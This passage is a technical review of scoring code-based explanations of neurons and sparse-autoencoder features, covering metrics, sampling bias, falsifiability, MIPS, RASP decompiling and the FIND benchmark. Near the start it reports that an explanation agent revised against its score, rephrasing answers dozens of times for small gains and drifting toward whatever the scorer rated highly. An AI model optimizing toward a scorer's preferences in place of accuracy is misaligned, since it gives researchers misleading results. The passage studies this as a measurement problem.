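Parkhamchuk and Payne ran a less favorable comparison. Their baseline was Delphi, a library from the research group EleutherAI that writes descriptions from activating examples and scores them by detection and fuzzing. They first checked Delphi's explanations of 50 features in Gemma-2-2B by hand and judged 19 of them inadequate. Seven had the wrong breadth, seven described the input when the feature was about the model's next token, three were hard to read, and two were false. One of the false explanations mentioned "short substrings" for a feature that responds to tokens ending in "u".

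They then built an agent to fix these faults. It could sample weak activations, write positive examples, negative ones and matched pairs, try to break its own hypothesis, amplify the feature and observe the effect on the output, and score its drafts. The same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote and judged the explanations. For 27 features, the mean scores over detection, fuzzing and a third test based on text embeddings were:

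| Explanations from | Mean score | Features on which it did best |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 83.8% | 13 |
| Agent | 81.6% | 13 |
| Human experts | 67.6% | 1 |

The agent cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature and did not beat the cheaper pipeline, partly because it revised too much. In several runs it found a correct explanation and then revised it into a worse one. On one feature it rephrased its answer 45 times for a two-percent gain, without running another experiment. A simple script that tried several explanation styles and kept the one with the highest score beat both the agent and Delphi.

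The human result casts doubt on the scores. One expert wrote that a feature responds to parts of "so far", "thus far" and "to date", and got 59% on detection. Delphi's description mentioned only "so far" and got 97.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne think qualifications, even accurate ones, cause the scoring model to make mistakes. They also see weak evidence that the features themselves limit the scores, because many may have no clean one-sentence description. The study can't separate these causes, and 27 features is a small sample. But an explainer that revises against a score will learn to produce whatever the scorer rates highly, and here the scorer gave higher scores to short descriptions with no qualifications. In a program, "thus far" and "to date" would be two more conditions, and the interpreter would apply them exactly.

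## Running the program on held-out inputs and scoring it

The final step of the loop is to run the chosen program on the test set and compare its predictions with the unit's real activations. Researchers use several scores, and the same program can do well on one and badly on another. This is mainly because a typical unit is inactive on nearly every token, so a program can be right almost everywhere without capturing what activates the unit.

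### Hits, misses and false alarms

Here is an invented example. A sparse-autoencoder feature is active on 50 of the 10,000 tokens in a test set. A program predicts activity on 60 tokens and is right about 40 of them. Every token falls into one of four groups:

| | Feature active | Feature inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Program predicts activity | 40 true positives (TP) | 20 false positives (FP) |
| Program predicts no activity | 10 false negatives (FN) | 9,930 true negatives (TN) |

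The usual scores for yes-or-no predictions are ratios of these counts.

| Score | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.67 |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.80 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.73 |
| IoU | TP / (TP + FP + FN) | 0.57 |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) | 0.997 |

Precision is the share of the program's positive predictions that are correct, and it matters most when false positives are harmful. Recall is the share of the feature's activity that the program predicts, so it shows whether the program covers everything the feature responds to. Both are needed, because a program that predicts activity on every token has a recall of 1, and a program that predicts it only on a single token where the feature is active has a precision of 1. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give the example of a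 neuron that is active only on pictures of pets. The explanation "animal" gets perfect recall and "dog" gets perfect precision, but only "pet" gets a perfect IoU. They also warn that some studies treat the unit as a detector of the concept, instead of treating the concept as a prediction of the unit, which swaps the meanings of precision and recall.

F1 and IoU both penalize misses and false alarms, so either is a good default for yes-or-no programs. They always rank programs in the same order, because F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). F1 is the higher number, so it is risky to compare an F1 from one study with an IoU from another. IoU also extends beyond yes-or-no labels, and Hayes and colleagues apply it to whole grids of attention weights.

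Accuracy is a poor metric here because almost all tokens are inactive. The example program gets 99.7%, but a program that never predicts activity gets 99.5%.

Oikarinen and colleagues checked 18 scores for faults of this kind with two tests. Both start from a concept that describes a neuron well and labels marking the inputs where the concept is present. The missing-labels test deletes a random half of those labels, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds random labels until there are about twice as many, which imitates an explanation that is too broad. A good score should fall in both tests. The table gives the percentage of neurons for which each score fell by more than 0.001, averaged over eight settings with vision and language models.

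| Score | Half the labels missing | Twice as many labels |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 46 | 100 |
| Recall | 99 | 0 |
| F1 and IoU | 94 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 24 | 70 |
| Correlation | 99 | 100 |
| Correlation on top-and-random texts | 88 | 60 |

F1, IoU, correlation and two less common scores passed the tests. Most of the failures happen because the activity is rare. For example, if a concept is present in one input per thousand, deleting half its labels lowers accuracy by only 0.0005. For concepts present in more than a tenth of the inputs, every score except recall could detect extra labels. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the tests as a minimum requirement, so a score that passes may still have other faults.

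### Scoring the strength of a response

Pearson correlation, the usual score for simulated activations, compares the actual values and needs no threshold, so it suits graded programs such as the one for the "k" neuron. In the invented example, with activity written as 1 and inactivity as 0, the correlation is 0.73, nearly the same as F1. The two scores are similar because, when activity is rare, the correlation between two yes-or-no lists is close to the geometric mean of precision and recall, which here is √(0.67 × 0.80).

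Correlation ignores scale, which is a drawback if someone wants to put the predictions into the running model in place of the real activations. Normalized mean squared error takes scale into account. With a for the real activations, p for the predicted ones and a bar for the average,

NMSE = Σ(aᵢ − pᵢ)² / Σ(aᵢ − ā)²

A perfect program has an NMSE of 0, and a program that always predicts the average has an NMSE of 1. The example program has 30 wrong tokens, so its NMSE is 30/49.75, or 0.60. A program that identified exactly the right 50 tokens but predicted 2 instead of 1 would have a correlation of 1 and an NMSE slightly above 1, no better than a program that never predicts activity. Reporting both scores shows whether a program has the wrong pattern or only the wrong levels. Both scores depend heavily on the largest activations because they square or multiply the deviations.

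Exact match is the share of inputs for which the whole output is right. It suits functions with discrete outputs and no noise, such as the string function that turns "apple" into "flppa". It gives no credit for being close, so a program that reversed the word but did not change the letter would return "elppa" and score 0 on every input. Exact match is nearly useless on real activations, because no short program will reproduce a value such as 7.83, and a match on the inactive tokens is as uninformative as accuracy. Benchmarks of hidden functions, such as FIND, set their own pass marks.

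Yes-or-no scores also depend on the activity threshold. Suppose that 30 of the 50 active tokens in the example are strongly active and 20 are weakly active, and that the program identifies all the strong ones and half the weak ones. If the threshold rises so that only the strong tokens count, recall rises from 0.80 to 1.00 and precision falls from 0.67 to 0.50, even though the program and text are the same. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that this dependence is why scores on continuous values did somewhat better in another of their tests. They took neurons whose correct concept was known, mostly in the final layers of classifiers, and measured how reliably each score ranked correct explanations above incorrect ones. Correlation did best at 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.81 for F1 and IoU and 0.67 for recall. They caution that neurons in the final layer may differ from those in hidden layers.

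*Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) measures how recognizable a feature's pattern is without using any explanation. A judge saw five short texts, four that activated the feature and one intruder that did not, and had to pick the intruder. People found it 64% of the time, and 78% of the time when the four texts came from the top tenth of the feature's activations. Guessing would give 20%. In a variant, all five texts activated the feature, and the intruder differed only in how strongly it did so. Llama 3.1 70B found it 51% of the time at best, when four texts came from the top tenth and one from the bottom tenth. When the four texts activated the feature weakly, it did no better than chance.

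Paulo and Belrose saw no clear sign of features whose activation strength tracks how strongly a meaning is present. If that holds widely, a yes-or-no program gets a lower correlation score because of variation in strength that no sensible rule would predict, and F1 or IoU would be fairer. A report can easily give correlation alongside one of these scores.

### How the choice of test tokens hides false alarms

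When a component is rarely active, a test set with equal numbers of active and inactive tokens can miss the program's false alarms. In the invented example, a random sample of 100 tokens would usually contain one active token or none, so researchers might instead test on all 50 active tokens and 50 random inactive ones. But only 20 of the 9,950 inactive tokens cause false alarms, so a random sample of 50 contains 0.1 of them on average, and about nine samples in ten contain none.

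| | All 10,000 tokens | 50 active and 50 inactive (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 40 | 40 |
| False positives | 20 | 0.1 |
| Precision | 0.67 | close to 1 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| IoU | 0.57 | 0.80 |

A third of the program's alarms are false, but on the balanced set it appears to raise almost no false alarms. Balancing inflates precision most for programs that predict activity on many tokens. For example, a program that predicts activity on 1,000 of the 10,000 tokens, including all 50 active ones, has a precision of 0.05. On the balanced set, it would have about five false alarms and a precision of around 0.91.

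The top-and-random scores of Bills and colleagues have the same weakness. When Oikarinen and colleagues imitated that scheme with 25 texts from the most active 0.2% and 25 random ones, correlation failed to detect the extra labels for about 40% of the neurons, although it had passed both of their earlier tests. They offer this as the reason Huang and colleagues found low F1 scores for explanations that Bills and colleagues had scored very highly.

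Tests on generated text err in the opposite direction. The generative accuracy that Han and colleagues reported for SAGE is a kind of precision, so a description that covers only one of the things a feature responds to can get a perfect score. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest combining precision measured on generated text with recall measured on real text.

One can correct for the unequal sampling by counting each false alarm 199 times, since each inactive token in the balanced sample stands for 199 tokens in the full set. This is right on average but too unreliable to use with a sample this small. The corrected precision would still be 1 nine times in ten, and a single false alarm would lower it to 0.17. A program makes the correction unnecessary because it can run on all 10,000 tokens.

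### What running the code removes

Running code removes the simulator's effect on the score, including the randomness of its answers. If the program draws no random numbers, two people who run it on the same recorded activations should get exactly the same score. The main exception is a program that calls a trained component such as spaCy's tagger, whose labels can change from one version to the next, so the report should give the component's version along with the code.

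Even when an explanation is run as code, its score still depends on which text is used, where the threshold is set and how the sample is drawn. It also depends on the explainer, which may produce a different program on a second run. The size of these effects matters because people use scores to compare units, autoencoders and methods.

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured several of them for English explanations. They used sparse autoencoders on two language models, the small Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B, and aimed for about 250 active features per condition. They scored the explanations by simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. For purity, a model rates how clearly each text expresses the described concept, and the score shows whether the feature's strongest activations fall on the texts with high ratings. The team changed one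 part of the pipeline at a time:

| Part | Variants |
|---|---|
| Corpus | The Pile and C4 (both general web text), Wikipedia, GitHub code |
| Draw | Five random sets of ten texts, from the 100 most activating |
| Explainer | Gemini Flash, GPT-4o-mini |
| Wording | The original explanation and three paraphrases |
| Autoencoder | Three architectures |

Gemini Flash scored everything, so the study leaves out any variation that comes from changing the scorer.

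The team then divided the variance in the scores among the five parts. These are the percentages for Pythia-160M, from the table that also gives confidence intervals:

| Score | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Wording | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38 | 50 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Detection | 60 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Fuzzing | 48 | 11 | 11 | 29 | 0 |
| Purity | 24 | 63 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

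The study's main text gives somewhat different figures, such as 59% instead of 50% for the effect of the draw on simulation, but the order is the same. On Apertus-8B, the autoencoder's architecture had its largest share, 15%, for detection. The percentages for the five parts add up to about 100 and leave out differences between features, so they show only how the parts compare with one another. Van der Ben and colleagues call them approximate because they did not test every combination of variants.

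A second measure, the intraclass correlation (ICC), does take the features into account. It is the variance between features divided by the sum of that variance and the variance within each feature across conditions. An ICC near 1 means that features keep their scores when the pipeline changes, and van der Ben and colleagues call anything below 0.5 poor. Simulation had an ICC of 0.86 on Pythia-160M and 0.93 on Apertus-8B across paraphrases, but −0.02 and −0.05 across draws, so a feature's score on one draw did not predict its score on the next. Fuzzing was unstable even across paraphrases, at 0.24 and 0.27. The ten features with the highest simulation scores on one draw overlapped with the top ten on another no more than expected by chance.

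Feature 2208 in Pythia-160M got nearly the same description from all five draws, a variation on "algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions". Its simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73, 0.50, −0.01 and −0.18, while its detection score stayed at 0.65. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the noise came from the texts used for scoring.

Part of that noise may be specific to their setup. They describe simulation as a prediction for every token, but in the prompt they print, they ask for a single number per text, and a correlation over a handful of numbers is bound to be unstable. On both models, the average simulation score over all features was also highest in the third draw (0.52 and 0.46) and negative in the fifth (−0.12 and −0.13). If the draws were independent for each of more than 150 features, chance differences should have largely averaged out, so something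 shared by all features within a run probably affected the scores.

The finding that architecture hardly matters also needs qualifying. On Pythia-160M, the largest difference between architectures was 0.44 standard deviations, for simulation, and those two architectures scored about the same on fuzzing. On Apertus-8B, the means and standard deviations the study lists for detection imply a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations between two of the architectures, assuming groups of similar size, although the study describes all the differences on that model as small.

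None of this work tested programs, so the percentages don't carry over to them, but the direction of the effects does. Rewriting a program with new variable names and the same behavior doesn't change its score, so the wording column would be zero for programs. The draw still determines which examples the explainer sees, and therefore which program it writes, but it need not affect the scoring, because the program can run on every recorded token instead of ten texts.

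The choice of corpus still affects the results. On the Pile, the explainer described feature 7223 in Pythia-160M as bacterial species in the context of infection, and on GitHub code it described computer viruses. The simulation scores stayed fairly high throughout (0.69 to 0.88), perhaps because the simulator could apply a broad idea of infection to both. A program that searched for names from a list of bacteria would find no matches in the code. The corpus also determines which features can be tested. Of the 258 features in this part of the study that were active in the Pile sample, only 215 were active in the Wikipedia sample.

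Van der Ben and colleagues ask researchers to report the corpus, the sampling method, the number of draws, the explainer and at least one measure of stability. When the explanation is a program, the list should also include the threshold, the tokenizer and the library versions.

### The cost of testing on millions of tokens

Scoring a rarely active unit reliably takes a lot of text. In the example, the recall of 0.80 is based on 50 active tokens, so its margin of error is about ±0.11. At the same rate of activity, ten million tokens would include 50,000 active ones. That would bring the margin below 0.01, even after it is widened somewhat to account for dependence between tokens from the same text. For their Apertus-8B autoencoder, van der Ben and colleagues expect an average feature to be active on 0.24% of tokens. They had to sample 2,000 features to find about 250 that were active in a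 corpus of 10,000 short texts.

Tests with a simulator stay far below that scale. In the same study, detection used 20 texts of 32 tokens each, or 640 tokens per feature. The experiments on Pythia-160M still took 23,665 language model calls and almost 24 hours. The intruder task also needs a powerful model, so Paulo and Belrose fine-tuned a small text-embedding model as an alternative that takes less compute.

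Scoring a unit on ten million tokens with a simulator would cost roughly $1 just for reading the text, at an assumed price of ten cents per million tokens. That comes to $100,000 for a dictionary of 100,000 features, and the simulator's answers would cost extra. A function like `predict`, which uses only spelling, needs a few seconds of ordinary computing for the same text. All 100,000 programs would take around 80 hours on one processor core, or under three hours on 32 cores. Programs that use a parser are slower, but the parser only has to process the text once for all of them. Both methods also need the unit's real activations, which the subject model can record for every unit in a single pass over the text.

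## What a failed test refutes and what a passed test leaves open

The main argument for writing explanations as code is that test results can easily contradict them, which makes them falsifiable. A program has to return a value for every input, so testing it on ten million tokens gives ten million chances to show that it is wrong. A single run can be enough, and the author cannot reinterpret the program afterwards to fit the result.

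In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) want every claim about a model's internals to be falsifiable, reproducible (a second run finds the same mechanism) and predictive (the claim implies something about untested inputs). They rate four families of methods, not including programs, and none meets all three standards. Sparse autoencoders get a "maybe" for falsifiability and fail on reproducibility. Attention maps fail all three, because a picture of where a head attends may help intuition but doesn't rule anything out.

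### Why prose is harder to refute

GPT-4 explained one neuron in GPT-2 XL as "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". Suppose the neuron turns out to be silent on question marks. That is an error if the explanation covers all sentence-ending punctuation, but not if "specifically periods" narrows it. In code, the two readings are different programs:

```python
def broad(tokens):
    return [t.strip() in {".", "?", "!"} for t in tokens]

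def narrow(tokens):
    return [t.strip() == "." for t in tokens]
```

A silent question mark refutes `broad` and not `narrow`, and the explainer has to choose between them before the test.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, a 2023 study by Huang, Geiger and colleagues, found the phrase "related to" in more than 30% of GPT-4's explanations. "Mentions of pizza and related food items" might mean all Italian food or only the ingredients of pizza. Even "years between 2000 and 2003" leaves it unclear whether 2000 and 2003 count.

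### The "all and only" test

To test such sentences at all, Huang, Geiger and colleagues had to give them a fixed reading. They took an explanation to claim that the neuron is active on all and only the strings that refer to the concept. If a(q) is the neuron's activation on a string q, and S is the set of strings the explanation covers, the claim is

a(q) > 0 if and only if q ∈ S, for every test string q.

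For "years between 2000 and 2003", S contains "2001" but also "the year before 2002" and too many other paraphrases to list, so the team had to approximate it with a short list. An explanation written as a program doesn't need this step, because S is the set of inputs for which the program predicts activity. The team used regular expressions to decide which strings belonged to S when an explanation was about spelling, which GPT-3.5 classified unreliably.

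Under this reading, the explanation gives a false positive if the neuron doesn't activate on "2001" and a false negative if it activates on "pizza". The team tested for both errors on 300 neurons, chosen at random from those whose explanations had a simulation score of at least 0.8. They counted about 1,700 such neurons, while OpenAI's announcement gave just over 1,000. To find false positives, the team had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each explanation and put each one in a sentence. To find false negatives, they searched a large corpus for strings that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether the explanation covered them. In a manual check, over 95% of the test sentences were valid.

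The explanations had an average precision of 0.64, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.56. Pairing neurons with explanations at random gave an F1 of zero, so the explanations contained information about their neurons. But a neuron explained as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and one explained as reflexive pronouns was active on "themselves" but not "herself".

These figures depend on two choices that made the test harsh. Any activation above zero counted as active, although Bills and colleagues had based their explanations on the strongest activations, so weak responses to unrelated words lowered recall. The test sentences were also built to expose errors, so precision would be different on ordinary text. But neither choice explains why the simulation scores were such a poor guide to F1. Among the 300 neurons, the correlation between the two was −0.1. The range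 of simulation scores was narrow, which weakens any correlation, but an explanation that scored 0.95 was evidently no more reliable than one that scored 0.8.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues trace the mismatch to top-and-random scoring. In their example, a neuron is active only on "2000", but the explanation claims it is active on both "2000" and "2001". The false claim lowers the score only if "2001" appears in one of the five random texts. If a fraction p of all texts contain "2001", the chance of this is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, or about 5p when p is small. If one text in a thousand contains it, the wrong explanation gets a perfect score 99.5% of the time.

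A test of a program can also refute it only with the inputs the test includes. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) look for inputs that are more likely to refute an explanation. They observe that automatic explanations tend to be too broad and to treat a feature as if it had only one meaning. They therefore test explanations on near misses, chosen for their similarity to the activating sentences, and report that this exposes biases in existing methods. They also split each explanation into separate components, for features that respond to several things, and refine it along the branches of a tree instead of through a single sequence of revisions. Both changes improved the explanations. Each component could also be written as a condition in a program.

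### Whether the model uses the concept

Like the feature that counted missing expressions, a neuron might respond to years without affecting what the model does with them. In their second test, Huang, Geiger and colleagues therefore changed activations inside the running model. The experimenter records the neuron's value while the model processes "The year after 2000 is", then substitutes that value when the model processes "The year after 2023 is". If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001.

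The team ran experiments of this kind on converting units, comparing numbers, changing the tense of verbs and naming capital cities. These concepts covered 27% of the GPT-4 explanations. Since single neurons might have little effect, the team swapped whole groups, chosen at random, by the score of the relevant explanation, or by how closely their activations followed the concept in the test inputs. Neurons chosen by explanation had about the same effect as random ones, except on comparing numbers, where their effect was somewhat larger. Those chosen by activation had a far larger effect. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the whole layer's effect.

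This result counts against the explanations but is mildly encouraging for prediction. The neurons that best tracked the concept also mattered most to the output, so an accurate account of when a neuron is active may help identify where to intervene. The team never found a task on which changing a single neuron changed the answer as predicted. This may reflect the limited role of single neurons more than a flaw in the explanations, because a correct explanation of a neuron would fail this test if the model spread the concept over hundreds of them.

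### What one failure refutes

A wrong prediction refutes the exact program that made it, but not necessarily the idea behind it. The program for the comma neuron tested whether the previous token contained a comma. It would predict activity after "1,000", if the tokenizer kept that as one token. If the neuron were silent there, the program would be false, but the idea that the neuron responds after commas would survive with a small change:

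```python
def is_active(tokens):
    return [i > 0 and tokens[i - 1].strip() == "," for i in range(len(tokens))]
```

People rescue a prose explanation similarly, by deciding that it was never meant to cover the case it got wrong. But rescuing a code explanation leaves a record of the change, so anyone can see that the second program is a new hypothesis and ask for a new test.

The author can patch the program after every failure, until it is little more than a list of memorized exceptions. Each version would be falsifiable, but the author would never have to give up the original idea. Testing each revision on new text removes most of the benefit of such patches. Reporting the program's length next to its score also helps, because it shows readers how much code each gain in accuracy required.

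Real activations are noisy, so nearly every program for a real unit is false if taken literally. People claim only that the program is approximately right, and a test can't refute that claim until someone defines "approximately". The definition has to include a score, a pass mark, a body of text and a threshold for activity. It has to be fixed before the test, because a pass mark chosen afterwards can always be set just below the result.

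Whether a result counts as a failure also depends on the margin of error. If the claim is a recall of at least 0.80, a measured recall of 0.76 on 50 active tokens is compatible with it. The same result on 5,000 independent tokens would refute the claim, because it would be about seven standard errors too low.

Researchers may also be tempted to keep adding text until the score passes, which makes false passes more likely with ordinary statistical tests. Khera, in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, uses a running measure of evidence that stays valid whenever the researcher stops. The method also limits the expected share of false positives among the features accepted from a large dictionary. Khera uses it to test whether a feature is causally necessary by removing the feature and comparing the results, but a claim about a program's predictions needs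 the same protection.

### Different programs that pass the same test

A program that passes has matched the unit on the tested inputs, to within the tolerance. Other programs may have matched it equally well. Lee, Liu and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and has to choose between "el doctor" and "la doctora". One neuron determines whether the output is masculine. In the training data of the example, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, so two very different programs agree on every sentence:

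```python
def by_profession(person):
    return person.profession == "doctor"

def by_gender(person):
    return person.gender == "male"
```

Under one explanation of the neuron, the model infers gender from profession, which is a bias; under the other, the neuron only passes on the gender of the person in the sentence. Testing on more text in which the doctors are male and the nurses are female will never show which explanation is right. The test needs a female doctor or a male nurse, and somebody has to think of including one.

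Something similar seems to happen with real features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* examines features that stand out when a model works through a problem step by step. It concludes that, in the settings studied, sparse autoencoders can favor simple cues that accompany reasoning over reasoning itself. Both a program that looks for words such as "therefore" and an explanation that mentions reasoning could fit such a feature on ordinary text. Amplifying features in a small experiment also changed benchmark results very little.

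Testing more varied inputs narrows down which function a component computes, but it can't identify the mechanism, because two programs can give the same output for every possible input and still compute it differently. For example, a program can sort a list by repeatedly taking the smallest remaining number or by swapping neighbors, with the same result. An explanation of the mechanism describes these intermediate steps, so testing it requires evidence from inside the network.

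Removing or changing the unit is the most direct way to get causal evidence. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, describe explanations based on activations as correlational, since they show the contexts in which a feature appears but not what would change without it. They instead read each feature's effect from the weights, multiplying the direction it adds to the residual stream by the output matrix to list the tokens it should promote. They classed a feature as semantic if the top tokens formed a coherent group. In two sizes of Gemma-2, about a quarter of the features qualified, though this share depends on thresholds they set by inspection.

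They then set features to zero and measured the change in the score of the token each one should promote most. For comparison, they also removed a non-semantic feature of matched size that was active at the same position. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison features. So these features affect the output in the way the weights suggest. The test does not measure what activates them, which is what a program would predict, so the two kinds of evidence complement each other. For attention heads, a researcher can go further and replace the head's output with the program's.

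### MIPS: from network to Python

Another approach is to derive the program from the network's internal states. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) do this in *Opening the AI black box* with a method called MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis). MIPS works on recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and keep a hidden state, a vector that serves as memory. One function combines the old state with the new item to give the next state, and another turns the state into an output.

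MIPS has four steps:

1. Train networks of different sizes on a task, and keep the smallest one that gets every test example right.
2. Simplify its weights by transformations that leave its behavior unchanged, and round weights that are almost whole numbers.
3. Find the discrete values behind the hidden states. In a network that adds binary numbers, 10,000 recorded states fell into four tight clusters, which correspond to two bits: the output digit and the carry. Where the states encode integers, they lie on a grid. The values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, for example, are all multiples of 1.5 plus 0.2, so they stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5.
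4. Make a lookup table of how the discrete states change, search for the shortest formula that reproduces it, and put the formulas into a Python loop.

For binary addition, the core of the result is two lines, where `c` and `d` are the incoming digits, `a` is the output digit and `b` is the carry:

```python
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b + c + d > 1
```

Without any examples of human code, MIPS found a program that adds binary numbers column by column, the way children learn to add at school. Michaud and colleagues also proved, partly by hand, that the program is correct for binary numbers of any length, which no amount of testing could establish. But the proof applies to the network only as far as the program describes the network correctly, and the evidence for that is still a finite number of recorded states.

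MIPS solved 32 of 62 small tasks, meaning that it produced a program with 100% accuracy. GPT-4 Turbo, which saw only short lists of inputs and outputs and had three attempts, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not, so together they solved 43. The comparison can't show which is better, because the team kept only tasks that a recurrent network could learn perfectly. It does suggest that reading a network and guessing from examples find different programs.

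The failures show how much MIPS depends on a network storing its data cleanly as integers or bits. On one task, noise put a few wrong integers into the lookup table, and the search for an exact formula failed, although a person could still see the pattern. On tasks that ask for the most frequent number, the networks seem to have stored continuous quantities instead. Scale is another obstacle. The inputs were lists of 10 or 20 items, and the largest hidden state had 81 numbers. MIPS tries every way of matching clusters to bit patterns, which means 24 assignments for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four.

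Even a program taken from the weights isn't unique. For a network that sums the last five numbers in a list, MIPS produced this update rule when it skipped most of the simplification:

```python
next_a = -b + c + 190
next_b = b - c - d - e + x + 480
next_c = b - e + 8
next_d = -b + e - x + 472
next_e = a + b - e - 187
```

The simplified program stores the last five numbers and adds them up. With the right starting values, it gives the same output as the unsimplified program for every list. The unsimplified program is closer to the network's original coordinates, but the simplified one is the one a person can understand. Both describe the same computation in different variables, so calling the simplified program "the" mechanism involves a preference for simplicity as well as evidence.

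### RASP and the decompiling of transformers

Language models are transformers, and code explanations of them are more naturally written in RASP than in Python. RASP is a small language that Weiss and colleagues introduced in 2021, with three main operations. "Select" compares each position in a text with the others and returns a grid of matches. "Aggregate" uses the grid to collect information from the matching positions. Together they do what an attention head does. The third, an elementwise operation, transforms each position on its own, as an MLP does.

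One way to get such programs is to change the network. In *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), Friedman, Wettig and Chen train a transformer variant with discrete representations and discrete attention weights, so that people can read the trained network as a program. However, the program describes that variant, and an ordinary transformer trained on the same task may work differently.

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) first rewrite the whole of an ordinary small GPT-2-style transformer in a dialect of RASP. The rewrite is exact if the network's normalization steps can be replaced by simple linear ones. However, the resulting program is useless to a reader because it needs a variable for every path through the network. For the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, a one-layer network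 became 56 lines and a four-layer network became 16,201,616.

The second stage shortens the program. The method removes parts when doing so barely changes the output, and tries to replace the remaining matrices with named operations such as "the key is one position before the query". Both programs for finding the most frequent character shrank to three lines, which count the characters and pick the one with the highest count.

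For copying a string in which no character repeats, the core of the extracted program looks like this, in simplified notation:

```
prev   = aggregate(select(key=position, query=position, key == query - 1), token)
output = aggregate(select(key=prev, query=token, key == query), token)
```

The first line records the preceding character at each position. Suppose the string is "d b c" and the network has copied "d b" so far. The second line takes the current character, "b", finds the earlier position that has "b" before it, and returns the character there, "c". Researchers had already found attention heads that do this, called induction heads, in real language models.

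The team decided in advance that a program would count as faithful if, on at least 90% of inputs, it matched the network's prediction at every position that mattered. They trained the networks on inputs of up to about 50 tokens, but the extracted programs had to be faithful on inputs of up to 150. For each task, they kept the network that performed best on the longer inputs, and some others for comparison.

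| | Tasks where a network coped with longer inputs | Decompiled | Tasks where none did | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as copying and sorting | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Artificial languages with simple grammars | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The pattern fits an earlier conjecture that transformers handle longer inputs when the task has a short RASP program. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues also treat the failures as a finding, since a network that relies on rough shortcuts has no short program to extract. That is plausible, but a failure doesn't prove that no short program exists. They acknowledge that the method can miss one when the normalization can't be made linear, as happened with one of the bracket languages, or when an MLP doesn't split into simpler parts.

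Two of their results bear on the difference between prediction and mechanism. For strings in which no pair of adjacent characters repeats, they extracted two different copying programs from different networks. One tabulates three-character sequences in an MLP, and the other uses only attention. An explainer that saw only inputs and outputs could not tell which network used which program. The sorting program shows that a program extracted from the weights can contain parts that still need explaining. One of its lines is still a function fitted to the network, with no named operation to replace it. The team worked out what that line does by looking at sample inputs and outputs, which is how people interpret neurons.

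These results cover only networks with at most four layers, each trained on a single artificial task. The method also requires GPT-2's way of encoding positions, which most newer models have dropped. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could be written as a simple RASP program, because its training data is so varied, but they think parts of one might be. Nobody has tested this yet. Translating in the other direction is easier. A tool called Tracr compiles RASP programs into transformers, which gives researchers networks whose code they already know.

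## Benchmarks whose hidden functions are known code

No one knows the correct explanation of a real neuron. If the best program found for it scores 0.6, the explainer may have missed a better program, or the neuron may have no short description, and we can't tell which from the score. Testing explainers on functions that people wrote avoids this problem. The explainer sees only the function's inputs and outputs, not its code. Because the code is a perfect explanation, a low score must come from the explainer or the scoring.

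### The functions in FIND

Schwettmann and colleagues built FIND in 2023 on this principle. It contains 2,275 functions of four kinds:

| Kind | Number | Example | The explainer writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | 1,000 | x → ax + b, plus noise | Code and prose |
| String | 1,000 | "apple" → "elppb" | Code and prose |
| Entity | 200 | a word → how closely it relates to winter sports | Prose |
| Relation | 75 | country → capital, except in Asia | Prose |

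The numeric and string functions are mostly ordinary Python, with complications like those of real units. Among the numeric functions, 15% are sums or products of two simpler ones, 15% add random noise to the output, 15% are small neural networks trained to imitate a formula, and 15% have a corrupted interval. The formula stops applying inside the interval (or, in some functions, outside it), and the outputs there are random values close to the function's average. The explainer has to report where the interval begins and ends. Of the string functions, 70% chain simpler operations. The one in the table reverses the word and then replaces "a" with "b".

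The entity and relation functions pass their input to Vicuna-13B, an open language model, with an instruction. For an entity function, the instruction is to answer 1 if the word relates to a certain concept and 0 if it doesn't, and the function returns the probability of a 1. The examiners therefore know the instruction, but the function's behavior depends on how well Vicuna follows it. Words that people had listed for a concept scored 0.85 on average, and words for other concepts scored 0.08. But the words for hiking scored only 0.38, so an explainer could test the hiking function carefully and reasonably conclude that it was about something else.

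FIND has a separate test for each type of answer. For numeric code, the test is the error

error = Σ(f(x) − g(x))² / Σ f(x)²

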